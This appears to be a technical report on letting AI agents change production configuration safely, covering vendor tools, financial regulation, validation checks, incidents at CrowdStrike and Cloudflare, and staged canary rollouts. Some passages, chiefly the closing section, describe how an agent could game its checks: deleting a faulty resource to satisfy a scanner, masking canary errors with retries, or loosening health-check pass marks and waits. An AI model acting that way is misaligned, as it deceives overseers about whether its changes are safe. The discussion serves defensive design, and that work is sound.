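By late 2026, companies can buy agents with almost any level of autonomy. Some agents only recommend changes, while others create a flag and release the feature without waiting for anyone, and a single vendor may offer both. Cloudflare's *Introducing Flagship* (2026) describes a fairly autonomous workflow in which the agent turns on a flag for a small group, watches the results, and then expands the release or turns the flag off.

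| Product | What the agent can do | When a person steps in |
|---|---|---|
| AWS DevOps Agent, during incidents | Finds the flag that is probably responsible and recommends a value | An engineer makes the change |
| GrowthBook 4.4 | Everything a user can do in the app, including drafting changes | To approve changes wherever the company requires it |
| LaunchDarkly agent tools | Turn flags on or off, request approval and apply approved changes | To approve changes in environments that require it |
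| ConfigCat agent connection | Whatever its credential permits | To allow each call |
| Cloudflare Flagship | Turn a flag on, expand the release and turn it off | To set the boundaries beforehand |
| AWS scheduled experiments | Choose an idea, create a flag, have the code written, merge it and release it | If a step fails |

How a company configures its feature-flag product can matter more than which product it uses. GrowthBook lets companies require approval for changes in production while exempting test environments, and since version 4.4 the requirement can also cover kill switches. But approval rules come only with the Enterprise plan, while every plan includes the agent connection. A small company could easily connect an agent and then find that its plan doesn't let it require approval for the agent's changes.

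In AWS's scheduled version, a team sets a goal, such as getting 10% more visitors to add something to their cart. The agent thinks of a change and creates a flag that is off by default. A coding agent writes the feature, and the first agent reviews it. If the review finds a problem, the agent tries again, up to three times, before asking for help. Once the code passes review, the first agent merges it and tests the feature on 10% of traffic. AWS demonstrated this on a sample shop with simulated visitors, which shows that the parts work together but is little evidence of how safe the workflow is with real customers.

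AWS's sample instructions tell the agent to present its idea to the user before writing any code. This helps when an engineer is present, but on a scheduled run there may be nobody to read the proposal. The team can also rule out certain areas, such as payments. If it doesn't, the agent infers its limits from the code and production data.

Since June, Cloudflare's *Flagship API reference now available* (2026) has documented how programs and agents can create, update and delete Flagship flags without using Cloudflare's website. Flagship records each change field by field, which will help after an incident.

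Other vendors have added restrictions. In March, Okta (2026), which manages logins and access rights for other companies, added human oversight for destructive actions to its agent connection. Unleash, another flag service, applies the same policies to flags from agents and engineers and lets companies require approval for high-risk changes. If a company can't safely let agents change production, Unleash's *Using MCP to Control Your Feature Flags* suggests having the agents clean up old flags instead. This is a reasonable first job for an agent, provided somebody checks each flag's live value.

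### What the rules require

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance is not binding, but it is stricter than many of these products. It recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and requiring a person's approval for high-impact actions such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. A company that followed this literally would probably not let an agent change a setting that affects all its customers, even within fixed bounds. Letting the agent restore a recent, known value would be a sensible first exception.

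In the US, the SEC's market access rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit and capital limits, and to keep direct and exclusive control of those safeguards. The SEC brought its first case under this rule against Knight Capital. The rule covers orders, not configuration as such, but an order limit is a configuration value, so a broker that let an agent raise one alone would struggle to argue that its controls were adequate.

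The EU's rules cover changes more directly. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) governs IT risk at banks, insurers and other financial companies, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) supplies the details. Its section on changes, reproduced in Advisera's *Article 17*, applies to "all changes to software, hardware, firmware components, systems, or security parameters". The people or teams who approve a change must be independent of those who request it and carry it out.

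This makes no exception for small changes, so a European bank may struggle to let an agent change anything alone. The bank could perhaps have an independent team approve the bounds in advance and treat each change inside them as approved, if its lawyers and regulator accept that reading. AWS's scheduled workflow would be harder to defend, because the same agent requests the code, reviews it and merges it. Using a second copy of the agent as the reviewer would probably not make the approval independent, since both copies could easily make the same mistake.

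## Checking a change before release

Software can check a proposed value before any machine loads it, whether it came from an agent or a person. The simplest checks look only at the value and take milliseconds, while the most demanding need a working copy of the system and a recording of real traffic. It makes sense to run the simplest checks first, so that a typing mistake doesn't use up an hour of testing.

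### Format, range and linked settings

A format check confirms that numeric fields contain numbers, that required fields have values and that the file's syntax is correct. It would have stopped Google's June 2025 policy with blank fields, but it can't catch a timeout of 200 milliseconds that should be 2,000, because both are valid numbers.

*An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (2025) tested a format check on network equipment settings written by GPT-4o. Only 33.33% of the settings had valid syntax at first. When a checker returned the errors to the model, it fixed 87.5% of the faulty settings within five attempts. Even then, only 76.92% of the checked settings worked without errors when deployed. Some of the others assigned addresses inconsistently or left out rules for blocking traffic. The test was probably tiny, since 10 out of 13 is 76.92%.

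A range check compares the value with written limits, such as the invented shop's bounds on Setting A. Some limits are already in the code. Cloudflare's software had room for 200 features, and a file that exceeded this limit caused an outage in November 2025. Counting the features in each new file before sending it out would have prevented the outage. A range check misses values that are normally fine but wrong for current traffic.

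Other rules link several settings. Suppose the shop's website stops loading any page that takes longer than 2,500 milliseconds and shows an error instead. A database timeout of 3,000 milliseconds is within the range allowed for that setting, but customers would see the error before the database timed out. A rule that the database timeout must be shorter than the page timeout would catch this.

Somebody has to know a rule before a change can be checked against it. In the database program HBase, the setting for the maximum number of web server threads (parallel workers) must be higher than the number an outside library needs, which varies from machine to machine. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures*, discovered this undocumented rule and ten others like it in five mature systems.

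### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

A validator can also work from a wrong description of the program. On 19 July 2024, an update from the security software company CrowdStrike crashed customers' Windows machines. The update was a file of configuration data containing patterns that the installed program, called the sensor, compares with activity on the machine.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to February of that year, when the company added a new type of pattern for spotting attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The type's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

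Nobody noticed that the 21st value was missing because the tests and the first patterns all had a wildcard in that field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the value. Then CrowdStrike released two more patterns, one of which required a specific match in the 21st field. The validator checked the file against the definition and passed it. On customers' machines, the sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, read past the end and crashed Windows.

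CrowdStrike had described the same thing in both the definition and the code, but the validator used only the definition. Comparing the two when building the sensor would have exposed the mismatch. CrowdStrike added this comparison eight days after the crash.

Testing the new file in the real sensor would also have caught the fault. CrowdStrike had stress-tested the pattern type with a special test pattern, but it did not repeat the test for each new pattern. The test machine would have needed some ordinary activity after loading the file, because the crash came slightly later, when Windows next reported a message between programs. CrowdStrike now tests every new pattern. It also made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it, which protects customers even if a bad file gets through.

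### Dry runs and caps

A dry run shows what a change would do and lists every object it would affect, without making the change. A cap blocks any change that would alter more than a set number of objects. Both help against a request that looks correct but would affect far too many objects.

Cloudflare's outage of 20 February 2026 began with such a request. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses to Cloudflare, which announces to other networks that it will receive traffic for those addresses. Staff used to remove blocks by hand when a customer asked. Cloudflare considered this risky and automated it as part of the safety work that followed its 2025 outages.

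The task was supposed to ask an internal service for the blocks awaiting deletion and then delete them. According to *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026), the request contained the label `pending_delete` but gave it no value. The service filtered by that label only when it had a value, so it returned every customer's blocks, and the task began deleting them.

The task started at 17:56 UTC, and an engineer stopped it at 18:46. By then, it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks. Some customers could re-enable their own announcements. About 300 blocks had also lost related settings on Cloudflare's servers, which engineers did not finish restoring until 23:03. Tuber and Trumic give the duration as 6 hours and 7 minutes, but their timeline shows 5 hours and 7 minutes from the first withdrawal to the last repair.

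Cloudflare's engineers had tested the feature by following the steps a customer would take, but they did not test the task running by itself. The made-up data in the test environment was also too unlike the real data to reveal the problem.

A format check could have prevented the outage by rejecting the request because it lacked "true" or "false" after the label. Cloudflare now plans to tighten its format rules. A dry run on the real data would have listed all 4,306 blocks, when staff expected only those that customers had asked to remove. A list based on the made-up data might have looked fine.

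A cap on withdrawals would have limited the damage even if nobody had read the list. The task withdrew about 22 blocks a minute, so a cap of 1% of the blocks, or 43, would have stopped it after about two minutes. The cap has to count changes over a period, like an agent's hourly limit, instead of within a single request. Cloudflare is planning to automatically stop withdrawals that are too fast or too broad.

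Occasionally a large change is correct, and a person can raise the cap for that change. An agent should not be able to raise the cap itself. A cap on the number of objects changed does not protect against a bad change to Setting A, which is a single object that affects every customer.

A badly built dry run can do damage. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitoring program whose dry runs saved their results in the production record. The program's automated tests also added fake failures to its real history, about three times a day for roughly two months. The safest solution is to run dry runs and tests with credentials that can't write to production.

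### Tests with the new value

The checks described so far don't run the code that uses a setting. As Xu and colleagues pointed out, many programs also don't check their failure-handling settings at startup. In six widely used programs, between 14.0% and 93.2% of the backup, recovery and error-handling settings went unchecked at startup. At one large storage company, errors that stayed hidden after startup accounted for 47.6% of customers' configuration problems but 75% of the severe ones.

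In one case, somebody had given Squid, a program that relays web traffic, the location of a helper program that did not exist. Squid ran normally for days, until it needed the helper to tidy its logs. It then hung for more than seven hours, and the fault took 48 hours to diagnose.

Xu and colleagues built PCheck, which finds the code that will later use each setting and runs a harmless imitation of that code at startup. PCheck caught 44 of 58 real errors of this kind and took less than a second. On 830 configuration files from mailing lists and forums, it reported 282 errors and raised three false alarms. But about two-thirds of the reported errors depended on the machine. For example, some files named a path that did not exist on the researchers' computers. Many of these values were probably correct on their original machines.

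Sun and colleagues went further by reusing tests that programmers had already written. Such tests normally run with default or fixed settings. The researchers changed them to read the values proposed for release, so they ran the affected code as production would. This can reveal a hidden bug in the code even when the new value is valid. While preparing the tests, they found 14 previously unknown bugs, 12 of which had been in the code for more than five years.

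They also collected 64 real failures from the five systems. In 51 the value was wrong, and in the other 13 a valid value exposed a bug. *Configuration Validation with Large Language Models* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2023) later tested a language-model validator called Ciri on the 51 wrong values.

| Method | Wrong values caught, of 51 | Bugs exposed by valid values caught, of 13 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
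| PCheck | At most 41 | 0 | Under a second |
| Existing tests, adapted automatically | 41 | 10 | About 2 minutes to 2 hours per file, depending on the system |
| The same tests after small manual edits | 51 | 11 | Not given separately |
| Ciri with Claude 3 Opus | 45 | Not tested | 20 to 60 seconds per file |

The adapted tests did less well on the 1,055 errors that the researchers planted, missing 28.4% of them. For most of the missed errors, no test ran the relevant code or checked the relevant result. Few tests measure speed, for example. The shop's tests could easily pass with a database timeout of 200 milliseconds, because a small test database responds almost immediately.

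Sun and colleagues report no false alarms on 92 public configuration files. This count is generous, because 76 of the 85 values they classed as wrong would have worked in their original setting. These values failed because the test server lacked certain files or addresses, or because the tests came from a newer version of the software. A company can avoid most such alarms by making its test environment match production.

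### Replaying real traffic

To replay traffic, engineers record real requests and send copies to two test systems, one with the old value and one with the new. They then compare the two systems' errors, speeds and responses. This is expensive because the test systems must be large enough to behave like production. Engineers must also protect customers' data and make sure a replayed order doesn't charge anyone's card.

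Replaying an incident can reveal failed repairs that simpler checks miss. The system in *ORCA* (Gao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) wrote repairs to code or configuration for 150 real incidents. Of these repairs, 113 were valid patches, but only 45 ended the failure in a replay based on the incident's telemetry (its logs, request records and measurements).

At the invented shop, replaying an hour of traffic would show the damage from Setting A. For Setting B, it would show how many more orders the higher fraud threshold lets through, but not how many of those are fraudulent. The shop blocked orders with those scores in the past, so it never learned which would have led to losses. Past orders are more useful for judging a lower threshold, because the shop knows what happened to the orders it accepted.

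### Language models as validators

Ciri caught 45 of 51 faulty cases, which is impressive for a tool that needs no hand-written rules. It gives a model the configuration file, a few solved examples and some of the code that uses the settings. It asks the same question several times and keeps the most common answer. But all 51 cases used faulty files, so we can learn little from them about false alarms.

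Lian and colleagues also tested eight models on equal numbers of good and deliberately broken files from ten open-source systems. Claude 3 Opus flagged 91% of the broken files, but only 65% of the files it flagged were broken. These averages imply it also flagged roughly half the good files. If the shop used it on 50,000 changes a year, nearly all of them harmless, it would raise almost 25,000 false alarms. Claude 3 Sonnet missed a few more broken files but would have raised far fewer false alarms.

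The models' F1 scores averaged about 0.8 for spotting invalid formats and out-of-range values, but only about 0.3 for rules that link settings or depend on the software version. Ordinary software can already check formats and ranges easily, so a company would most need the models for the rules they handled worst. Documentation could also mislead them. One file described an error rate as a percentage from 0 to 100, although the program used a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-3.5 rejected a correct value of 0.01.

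Current models are much stronger, but more recent work suggests that what a validator can read matters as well as how capable it is. *$\lambda_A$* (2026) tests a rule-based checker for the configuration files of AI agents. When the checker read only those files, 54% of its alarms were correct. This rose to 96% when it also read the accompanying code, because the code supplied most of what had seemed to be missing. *Towards Secure Cloud-Native Computing* (2026) likewise found that a model was inconsistent on simple lists of settings and passwords, whose effect often depends on the rest of the system.

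*CatchBench* (2026) tested how well validators find unnecessary capabilities in 1,187 agent configurations. A language model achieved an F1 score of 0.695, compared with 0.648 for a set of simple rules and about 0.60 for flagging every capability, so its advantage was small. The correct answers came from agreement between two other models, which makes even that advantage hard to interpret.

For now, a language model is most useful for pointing out possible problems while an agent is still drafting a change, before the slower tests run.

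### When an agent checks its own change

An agent that misunderstands a setting will probably repeat the misunderstanding when it checks its work. If it believes a timeout is in seconds when the program uses milliseconds, it may write both the value and the test in seconds. The test would pass, and the agent could honestly report that it had tested the change.

*IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) gives a similar example. A configuration file left a server's disks unencrypted, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to repair it. The model removed the server's public internet address, which looks like a security improvement, but left the disks unencrypted. A separate security scanner still found the original problem. After receiving the scanner's report, the model encrypted the disks on its second attempt.

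Chauhan tested three models on repairing 70 faulty files. Every repair had valid syntax, but in single attempts only 32% to 50% removed the original problem without creating another that a scanner could detect. When the models could see the scanner's results and try up to two more times, 68% to 92% of repairs succeeded.

Some of this improvement may not be real, because the same scanner gave the models feedback and graded their final answers. A model could have passed by deleting the faulty server from the file, since the scanner would then have found no faults. A company should therefore keep some checks that the agent doesn't see while it is working.

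The outside checker should also make the final decision. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) tested this on 160 false alarms and 40 confirmed bugs in ordinary code. A language model set up each case for a program analyser, software that works out mathematically what code can do. When the analyser made the final decision, it dismissed 102 of the false alarms and none of the bugs. When the model saw the same results and decided instead, it dismissed 98 false alarms and four real bugs.

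This suggests that a language model should be able to block a configuration change that has passed every other check, but not approve a change that has failed one. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026) applies a version of this rule by accepting a model's repair only if it passes a format check and separate detection tools find no fault.

An independent checker also needs its own source of facts. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find settings that had drifted from their written values when their tools sometimes returned wrong information. A single agent completed 27.3% of the tasks correctly, while two agents that compared the results of different tools averaged 50.0%.

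### What a program should do with a bad value

Some bad values will pass every check, so the program that loads them needs a safe response. After its 2025 outages, Cloudflare reviewed how its critical products handle bad configuration. It prefers that they "fail stale", which means continuing with a stored copy of the last configuration believed to work. If that isn't possible, the product either "fails open", serving traffic with reduced functions, or "fails close", refusing to serve it.

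Keeping the old value is usually right because the system was working with it a moment ago. The program should store a copy on disk, since a restarted server has nothing in memory. It should also alert someone, or it could run on old settings for months. The old value is a bad choice when the change was meant to remove a danger, such as a dismissed employee's access.

Running without the feature is suitable when customers can do without it, as with the shop's recommendations panel. Other parts of the system must be able to tell that the feature is missing. In Cloudflare's November outage, returning a clear "no score" instead of a bot score of zero would have let websites decide what to do.

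Stopping is right when continuing could cause more harm than an interruption. A trading router that can't read its order limit should not send orders. In the shop, the choice depends on the setting and on whether the server has an earlier value:

| Setting | If an earlier value exists | If none exists |
|---|---|---|
| Database timeout | Keep it | Use a tested default of 2,000 milliseconds |
| Recommendations panel | Keep it | Leave the panel off |
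| Fraud threshold | Keep it and alert staff | Hold orders until a person can check them |
| Staff allowed to issue refunds | Keep it, unless the change removed someone | Refuse refunds |

Some programs instead replace a bad value with one of their own. ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers, keeps a set number of old snapshots of its data. If somebody sets this number below three, ZooKeeper logs a warning and uses three. The substitution is harmless here, but an agent that reads only the configuration file would wrongly conclude that its value was in use. A program that substitutes a value should report the one it is using, so that the agent and its reviewer can compare it with the one they approved.

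These responses work only if the program detects the problem when it loads the value. CrowdStrike's sensor accepted its file and then crashed. A program that restarts after such a crash may load the same file and crash again. To avoid this, the program could mark each new file as unproven until it has run normally with that file for a few minutes. If it crashes before then, it should restart with the previous file.

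## Releasing a change in stages

A staged rollout limits the harm from faults that get past every earlier check. The new value goes first to a small group, the canary, and the release widens only if that group stays healthy, so most users never receive a bad change.

### One rollout, step by step

Suppose the example shop's agent has cut the database timeout to 200 milliseconds. Nobody has set bounds on the value, and it has passed the tests. The rollout software loads the new value on one of the shop's 100 servers, which handles about 1% of requests.

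The software compares this server's error rate with that of a control group of servers still using 2,000 milliseconds. If the canary is clearly worse, the software restores the old value and alerts the team. Otherwise, it waits for a set period, called the bake time, and then extends the change to 10% of the servers, then half, then all of them, repeating the comparison at every stage.

*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) explains why the control group matters in the Service Health Checker, which every code and configuration change at Meta has to pass. A fixed limit, such as an error rate below 1%, catches severe faults on steady measurements. But traffic rises and falls through the day and week, and a comparison with unchanged machines allows for this because the same swings affect both groups.

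Each of Meta's health checks has a measurement, a pass mark and a rule about which stages it applies to. An engineer writes "request error rate" once, and the system works out which machines have the change and which to compare them with. Every service also starts with default checks on crashes, errors, and processor and memory use. Most teams never changed these checks, so Meta gained more from improving the defaults than from helping individual teams write better checks.

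When a check fails, most of Meta's pipelines roll back the change, and some pause and call an engineer. The rollback takes little work because it affects only the machines that have already received the change.

The software has to measure the canary separately because the shop can't rely on its ordinary alerts to catch a problem there. Suppose 0.1% of the shop's requests normally fail, and an alert fires when the site-wide rate passes 1%. If the bad timeout on one server in 100 makes nearly a third of that server's requests fail, the site-wide rate rises only to 0.4%, so no alert fires and the rollout continues.

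LaunchDarkly's *Ship AI-built code with AgentControl or CodeControl* advises teams to test the automatic stop by causing errors on purpose in a test environment and confirming that the rollout reverses. It also recommends starting with 5% to 10% of traffic.

### Who goes first

A company can divide its stages by machine, region, user or type of customer. Each method can hide certain faults.

| Stages by | Main advantage | Faults it can hide |
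|---|---|---|
| Machine | Limits crashes to a few machines and makes comparison easy | Overload of a database that all machines share, since the control group slows down too |
| Region | Shows the effect on systems that a whole region shares | Faults that depend on another region's hardware, payment methods or busy hours |
| User | Each customer sees one consistent version | Crashes while loading the flag's rule, which every server may receive at once |
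| Customer type | Protects the customers who would lose most | Faults in features that the first group doesn't use |

Turning on a flag for 1% of users limits who gets the feature, but it may not limit which servers receive the change. Each server needs the flag's rule to work out which users are in the 1%, so a flag service may send the rule to every server within seconds. If the rule itself crashes the program, it could do so on all of them.

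Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment practices* describes how Azure, its cloud division, combines several methods. Changes go first to two canary regions, which run most Azure services and include some invited customers. A pilot phase then adds more kinds of hardware, and after that the change spreads region by region. Azure stores backup copies of data in pairs of regions, and a change reaches one region of a pair before the other so that a fault doesn't affect both at once. For the same reason, AWS avoids changing several of a region's availability zones (separate groups of data centres) at the same time.

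A canary should be small but varied, and these aims conflict. Google Cloud keeps its first waves small and adds artificial requests that imitate what customers commonly do. It also groups similar customers and raises an alert when one group's service gets worse, even if the average looks normal. Grouping customers can help catch a setting that breaks checkout in only one currency, for example, because other customers' successful orders would hide the failures in an average.

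### The damage from a bad setting

A simple formula estimates the harm from a setting that makes requests fail:

**failed requests = traffic × share exposed × added failure rate × duration**

If the shop pushes the short timeout everywhere and takes 25 minutes to undo it, as Cloudflare did with a change of its own in December 2025, 1,000 requests a second × 1 × 0.30 × 1,500 seconds gives 450,000 failed requests. If the shop stops the change after 10 minutes at the 1% stage, 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.30 × 600 gives 1,800 failed requests, which is 250 times fewer, mostly because the group is smaller.

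Larger stages prevent fewer failures. AWS's *Using predefined deployment strategies* (2026) lists ready-made rollout plans for AppConfig, the company's service for settings and flags. One recommended plan adds 20% of machines every six minutes. If the first 20% received the bad timeout immediately and an alarm triggered a rollback after 10 minutes, the timeout would affect 20% of the shop's machines for six minutes and 40% for four. About 50,000 requests would fail, still only a ninth as many as with the global push.

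The formula assumes that harm grows in proportion to the share of traffic exposed, but crashes can break this assumption. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that tests new code before release by replaying real requests. Some of the new code's calls still reach live services. In one case, a changed ranking program sent data in the wrong shape to a shared prediction service. The affected workers (the running copies of that service) could not handle any more requests until someone restarted them.

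The same thing could happen at the shop. Suppose a new feature is on for 1% of users, or 10 requests a second, and each request crashes the server that handles it. If a crashed server takes several minutes to restart and requests go only to servers that are still running, all 100 servers will be down in about ten seconds. The formula would have given a failure rate of only 1%.

For faults like this, the number of machines that the canary's requests can reach matters more than the share of all requests they make up. Where it can, Meta sends test traffic to separate copies of the services involved. Over 90 days, workers in these copies exited abnormally more than 200,000 times without directly affecting the workers that serve users. Separate copies of the prediction service would need too much scarce hardware, so Meta restricts test requests to a fixed subset of that service's workers.

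### What a small canary cannot see

A 1% canary reveals the bad timeout within seconds, but a fault that raises the error rate from 0.1% to 0.2% is much harder to see. If the canary receives 10 requests a second, it normally has about six failures in ten minutes. With the fault it would have about 12, and chance alone could sometimes produce that many.

Statisticians use a standard formula for the number of requests needed in each group:

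**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

Here p₁ is the normal error rate and p₂ is the rate with the fault. The 1.96 sets the test at the 5% level, which means it will wrongly report a difference for one in 20 harmless changes. The 0.84 gives it 80% power, so it will detect a real fault of this size four times out of five. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.002, n is about 23,500, which the canary needs 39 minutes to handle.

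The waiting time is n, the number of requests needed, divided by the number the canary handles each second. The formula for n divides by the square of the difference between the two error rates, so a fault that adds half as many errors takes roughly four times as long to detect, or slightly less when errors are rare.

| Error rate with the fault (normally 0.1%) | Requests needed in each group | Wait at 1% of traffic | Wait at 10% of traffic |
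|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,060 | 2 minutes | 11 seconds |
| 0.5% | 2,930 | 5 minutes | 29 seconds |
| 0.2% | 23,500 | 39 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 0.11% | 1.65 million | 46 hours | 4.6 hours |

The small first canary stage is there to catch severe faults. Once it has ruled those out, the shop loses little by widening the release quickly to look for subtle ones. The test for a subtle fault needs 23,500 requests whether they arrive in 39 minutes or in four, and the fault causes about 24 extra failures either way.

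The shop can therefore start with the smallest fault it wants to catch and work backwards. One possible plan takes 80 minutes:

| Share of traffic | Wait | Requests in the canary | Smallest error rate it would usually catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 minutes | 6,000 | 0.34% |
| 10% | 10 minutes | 60,000 | 0.16% |
| 50% | 1 hour | 1.8 million | 0.11% |

If the shop doesn't mind missing faults that raise the rate to less than 0.2%, it can skip the last stage and finish in 20 minutes. These numbers are slightly optimistic because the formula treats every request as independent, but a customer whose page fails will often reload it and fail again.

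Some faults appear only after enough time has passed, as well as enough requests. Microsoft waits long enough for a change to reach both office workers in the morning and gamers in the evening. For Setting B, the fraud threshold, the wait would have to be at least a month, because fraud losses take that long to appear. During that month, a 1% stage would expose 30,000 orders to the new threshold instead of 3 million. Few teams would wait that long, but they would learn almost nothing about fraud from a shorter rollout.

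#### False alarms

The 5% significance level is too loose for a company that makes many changes. If the shop makes 200 harmless changes a day and tests each one once, about ten tests will wrongly show an effect. Around half of those will show a rise in errors and stop a rollout needlessly. Testing ten measurements at several stages would produce many more false results.

KL and colleagues call a noisy check "worse than no check at all" because its owner learns to ignore it. Meta now shows each team how often its checks have been wrong. Before a team changes a check, it can replay the new version against 30 days of past data, including known incidents. Over one year, this and other improvements cut the false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%. Teams can also skip a check on the smallest canaries, where there is too little data for a useful result.

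Checking too often also causes false alarms. The formula applies to a single check after all 23,500 requests. Software that checks every minute and stops at the first bad result is much more likely to stop a harmless change by chance. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes how Netflix solved this with a test that keeps the false-alarm rate below a chosen limit however often the software checks. A rollout can therefore stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The test can also detect changes that an average would miss, such as a few pages becoming very slow.

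### How long large companies wait

Published waiting times range from minutes to weeks. Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code* quotes AWS's rules for its own software, which come from a guide announced in AWS's *New Amazon Builders' Library Article* (2020). Each wave begins with a "one-box" stage, which AWS's *Use staggered deployment and release strategies* defines as a single unit, such as one server. AWS can also require a minimum number of requests before moving on, such as 100 to a particular operation. Those 100 requests show that the new code has run, but by the formula above they would reliably reveal only error rates of several percent or more.

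*Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes how Microsoft releases different kinds of change at different speeds on Front Door, a network that, like Cloudflare's, sits in front of customers' websites.

| Company and type of change | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| AWS, its own software | At least 1 hour after each one-box stage, 12 hours after the first regional wave and 2 to 4 hours after each later one |
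| AWS AppConfig, customers' settings and flags | 30 minutes to reach everyone, then 30 minutes of monitoring, in one recommended plan |
| Google Cloud, software and configuration | Typically one week in total |
| Azure Front Door, software | About 2 to 3 weeks in total |
| Azure Front Door, shared security data | Several stages with a bake time of over 12 hours |
| Azure Front Door, customers' own settings | About 20 minutes in total by March 2026 |

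Google Cloud starts a new wave only when the responsible team is at work, not at night or at the weekend. A wave that has already begun may finish outside those hours.

Microsoft's advice to customers about their own systems looks much stricter than the last row of the table. Its *Recommendations for safe deployment practices* tells them to treat flags and configuration as carefully as code, to measure bake times in "hours and days rather than minutes", and to wait longer with each larger group. But Front Door's customers expect changes to their own settings to take effect quickly. Before two outages in October 2025, Microsoft aimed to deliver these changes everywhere in 5 to 10 minutes. After the outages, it raised the time to about 45 minutes and added stages.

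*Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the wait was down to about 20 minutes by March 2026 and that Microsoft was aiming for 15. Each server now has a separate process that loads new settings first and handles no customer traffic, so a setting that crashes on loading should do no harm. This makes a shorter wait safe against crashes on loading, but not against faults that appear only in real traffic.

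### Cloudflare's Code Orange

After two outages in late 2025, Cloudflare ran a repair programme called Code Orange, which took a little over two quarters and finished in spring 2026. Its central tool is Snapstone, which bundles a configuration change into a package, releases it gradually, monitors health during the release, and reverses the change if something goes wrong. Teams could already release configuration this way, but each had to do a lot of work to set it up, and many had not done so.

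A package can contain a data file, like the one in the November outage, or a control flag, like the one in the December outage. Cloudflare says the finished work would have prevented both. If the oversized bot file appeared today, servers would reject it and keep using the old one, and the rollout would stop at a small percentage of traffic.

This is plausible for November, because the newer software crashed as soon as it loaded the file. But Cloudflare rebuilt that file every five minutes, and its post does not explain how Snapstone handles a new version that arrives before the last one has finished its stages. The December fault also showed immediately, but only on websites that used both the older software and the standard firewall rules, so a first stage with no such websites would not have revealed it.

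Teams decide which settings to put into packages, so they could leave out one that nobody has recognised as dangerous.

Cloudflare has also begun dividing its systems by type of customer. Workers, its service for running customers' own programs, now consists of several separate copies. The copy that handles only free customers gets each change first, and the most critical copies get changes last and more slowly. Free customers therefore bear more of the risk, which Cloudflare openly presents as part of the design.

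The programme also covered emergencies, because engineers had depended on Cloudflare's own products to reach their repair tools. They now have backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 people practised using it in April 2026. A set of engineering rules called the Codex now applies to all code. AI reviewers flag any change that seems to break a rule, and a person must then give the change extra review.

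### Many changes in one canary

Agents make staged rollouts harder because they produce more changes. If the shop spreads its 200 daily changes evenly over 24 hours and each takes 80 minutes, about 11 will be in progress at any moment. If errors rise in a canary that has received all 11, the software can detect the problem but not identify which change caused it.

Changes at large companies already overlap. In one week, Cloudflare started more than 50 releases of its Workers software, often before the previous one had finished. AWS's guidance, reproduced by Cloudaware, lists rapid follow-on releases without bake time as a common mistake.

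The simplest solution is to release changes one at a time, but at 80 minutes each the shop could release only 18 a day. It could queue only the changes to its riskiest settings and let the others overlap.

The shop could also choose a separate random group for each change. If two changes are each on for an independently chosen 10% of users, about a tenth of the users with the first change will also have the second, and so will about a tenth of the users without the first. The second change therefore affects both groups equally when the shop compares them. This works well for features, but a database timeout applies to a whole server, so each such change would need its own canary server. Separate groups also won't reliably reveal two changes that are harmful only in combination, since few users in the early stages have both.

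If the shop has already mixed the changes, it can undo half of them, see whether the errors stop, and repeat with the changes that could still be the cause. Engineers call this bisecting. Finding one bad change among 11 takes up to four rounds. If each round needs 39 minutes of data, four rounds take more than two and a half hours. Meta's *Trust but canary* (2026), a podcast introduction, mentions using machine learning to speed up this search and reduce unnecessary alerts.

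Labelling each request with the experiment that sent it can make the search unnecessary. In one of Meta's pre-release tests, replayed requests triggered a latent defect in a shared ranking service, whose workers kept crashing. The crash records identified the failing service but not the experiment sending the requests. When error records identify the experiment, Meta's monitors can stop that experiment and let the others continue. The label becomes less reliable as a request passes through more services.

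Nadgowda and colleagues also reduced the number of experiments. For a configuration change, their system checks which services use the setting and tests only those. Together with a similar rule for code, this cut the experiments run during code review by 25%. The shop could do the same for its agents' changes and skip a long rollout when a setting affects nothing that customers use.

An agent can also spoil the comparison between the canary and the control group by trying to fix errors during a rollout. If a new timeout causes errors in the canary and the agent raises the number of retries there, the canary may look healthy although the timeout is still bad. While a rollout is running, the agent should not be able to change anything else on either group.

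### Keeping the agent away from the pass mark

The criteria for passing a configuration change are usually configuration too. At Meta, a health check is a configuration object that the team responsible for a service can edit. If the shop works the same way and its agent can edit all configuration, the agent could loosen a health check's pass mark as easily as an alert threshold, and the 200-millisecond timeout would then pass.

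Raising the permitted error rate is only the most obvious way to weaken a check. The agent could also:

- limit the check to a later stage, so that it doesn't run on the canary;
- change what happens when data is missing, so that a canary that reports nothing passes;
- choose an easy canary, such as staff accounts that never buy anything;
- shorten the wait so that too few requests arrive.

An agent might do any of these for an innocent reason, such as quieting a noisy check, and teams at Meta sometimes wanted to delete checks for the same reason. The rollout software should therefore choose the canary and the control group, and the agent's credentials should not allow it to edit the stages, the waiting times or the pass mark. At Azure, central policies set the pace of a rollout and the required health signals, and developers cannot choose their own. This is a good model for agents because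 it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about a particular change.

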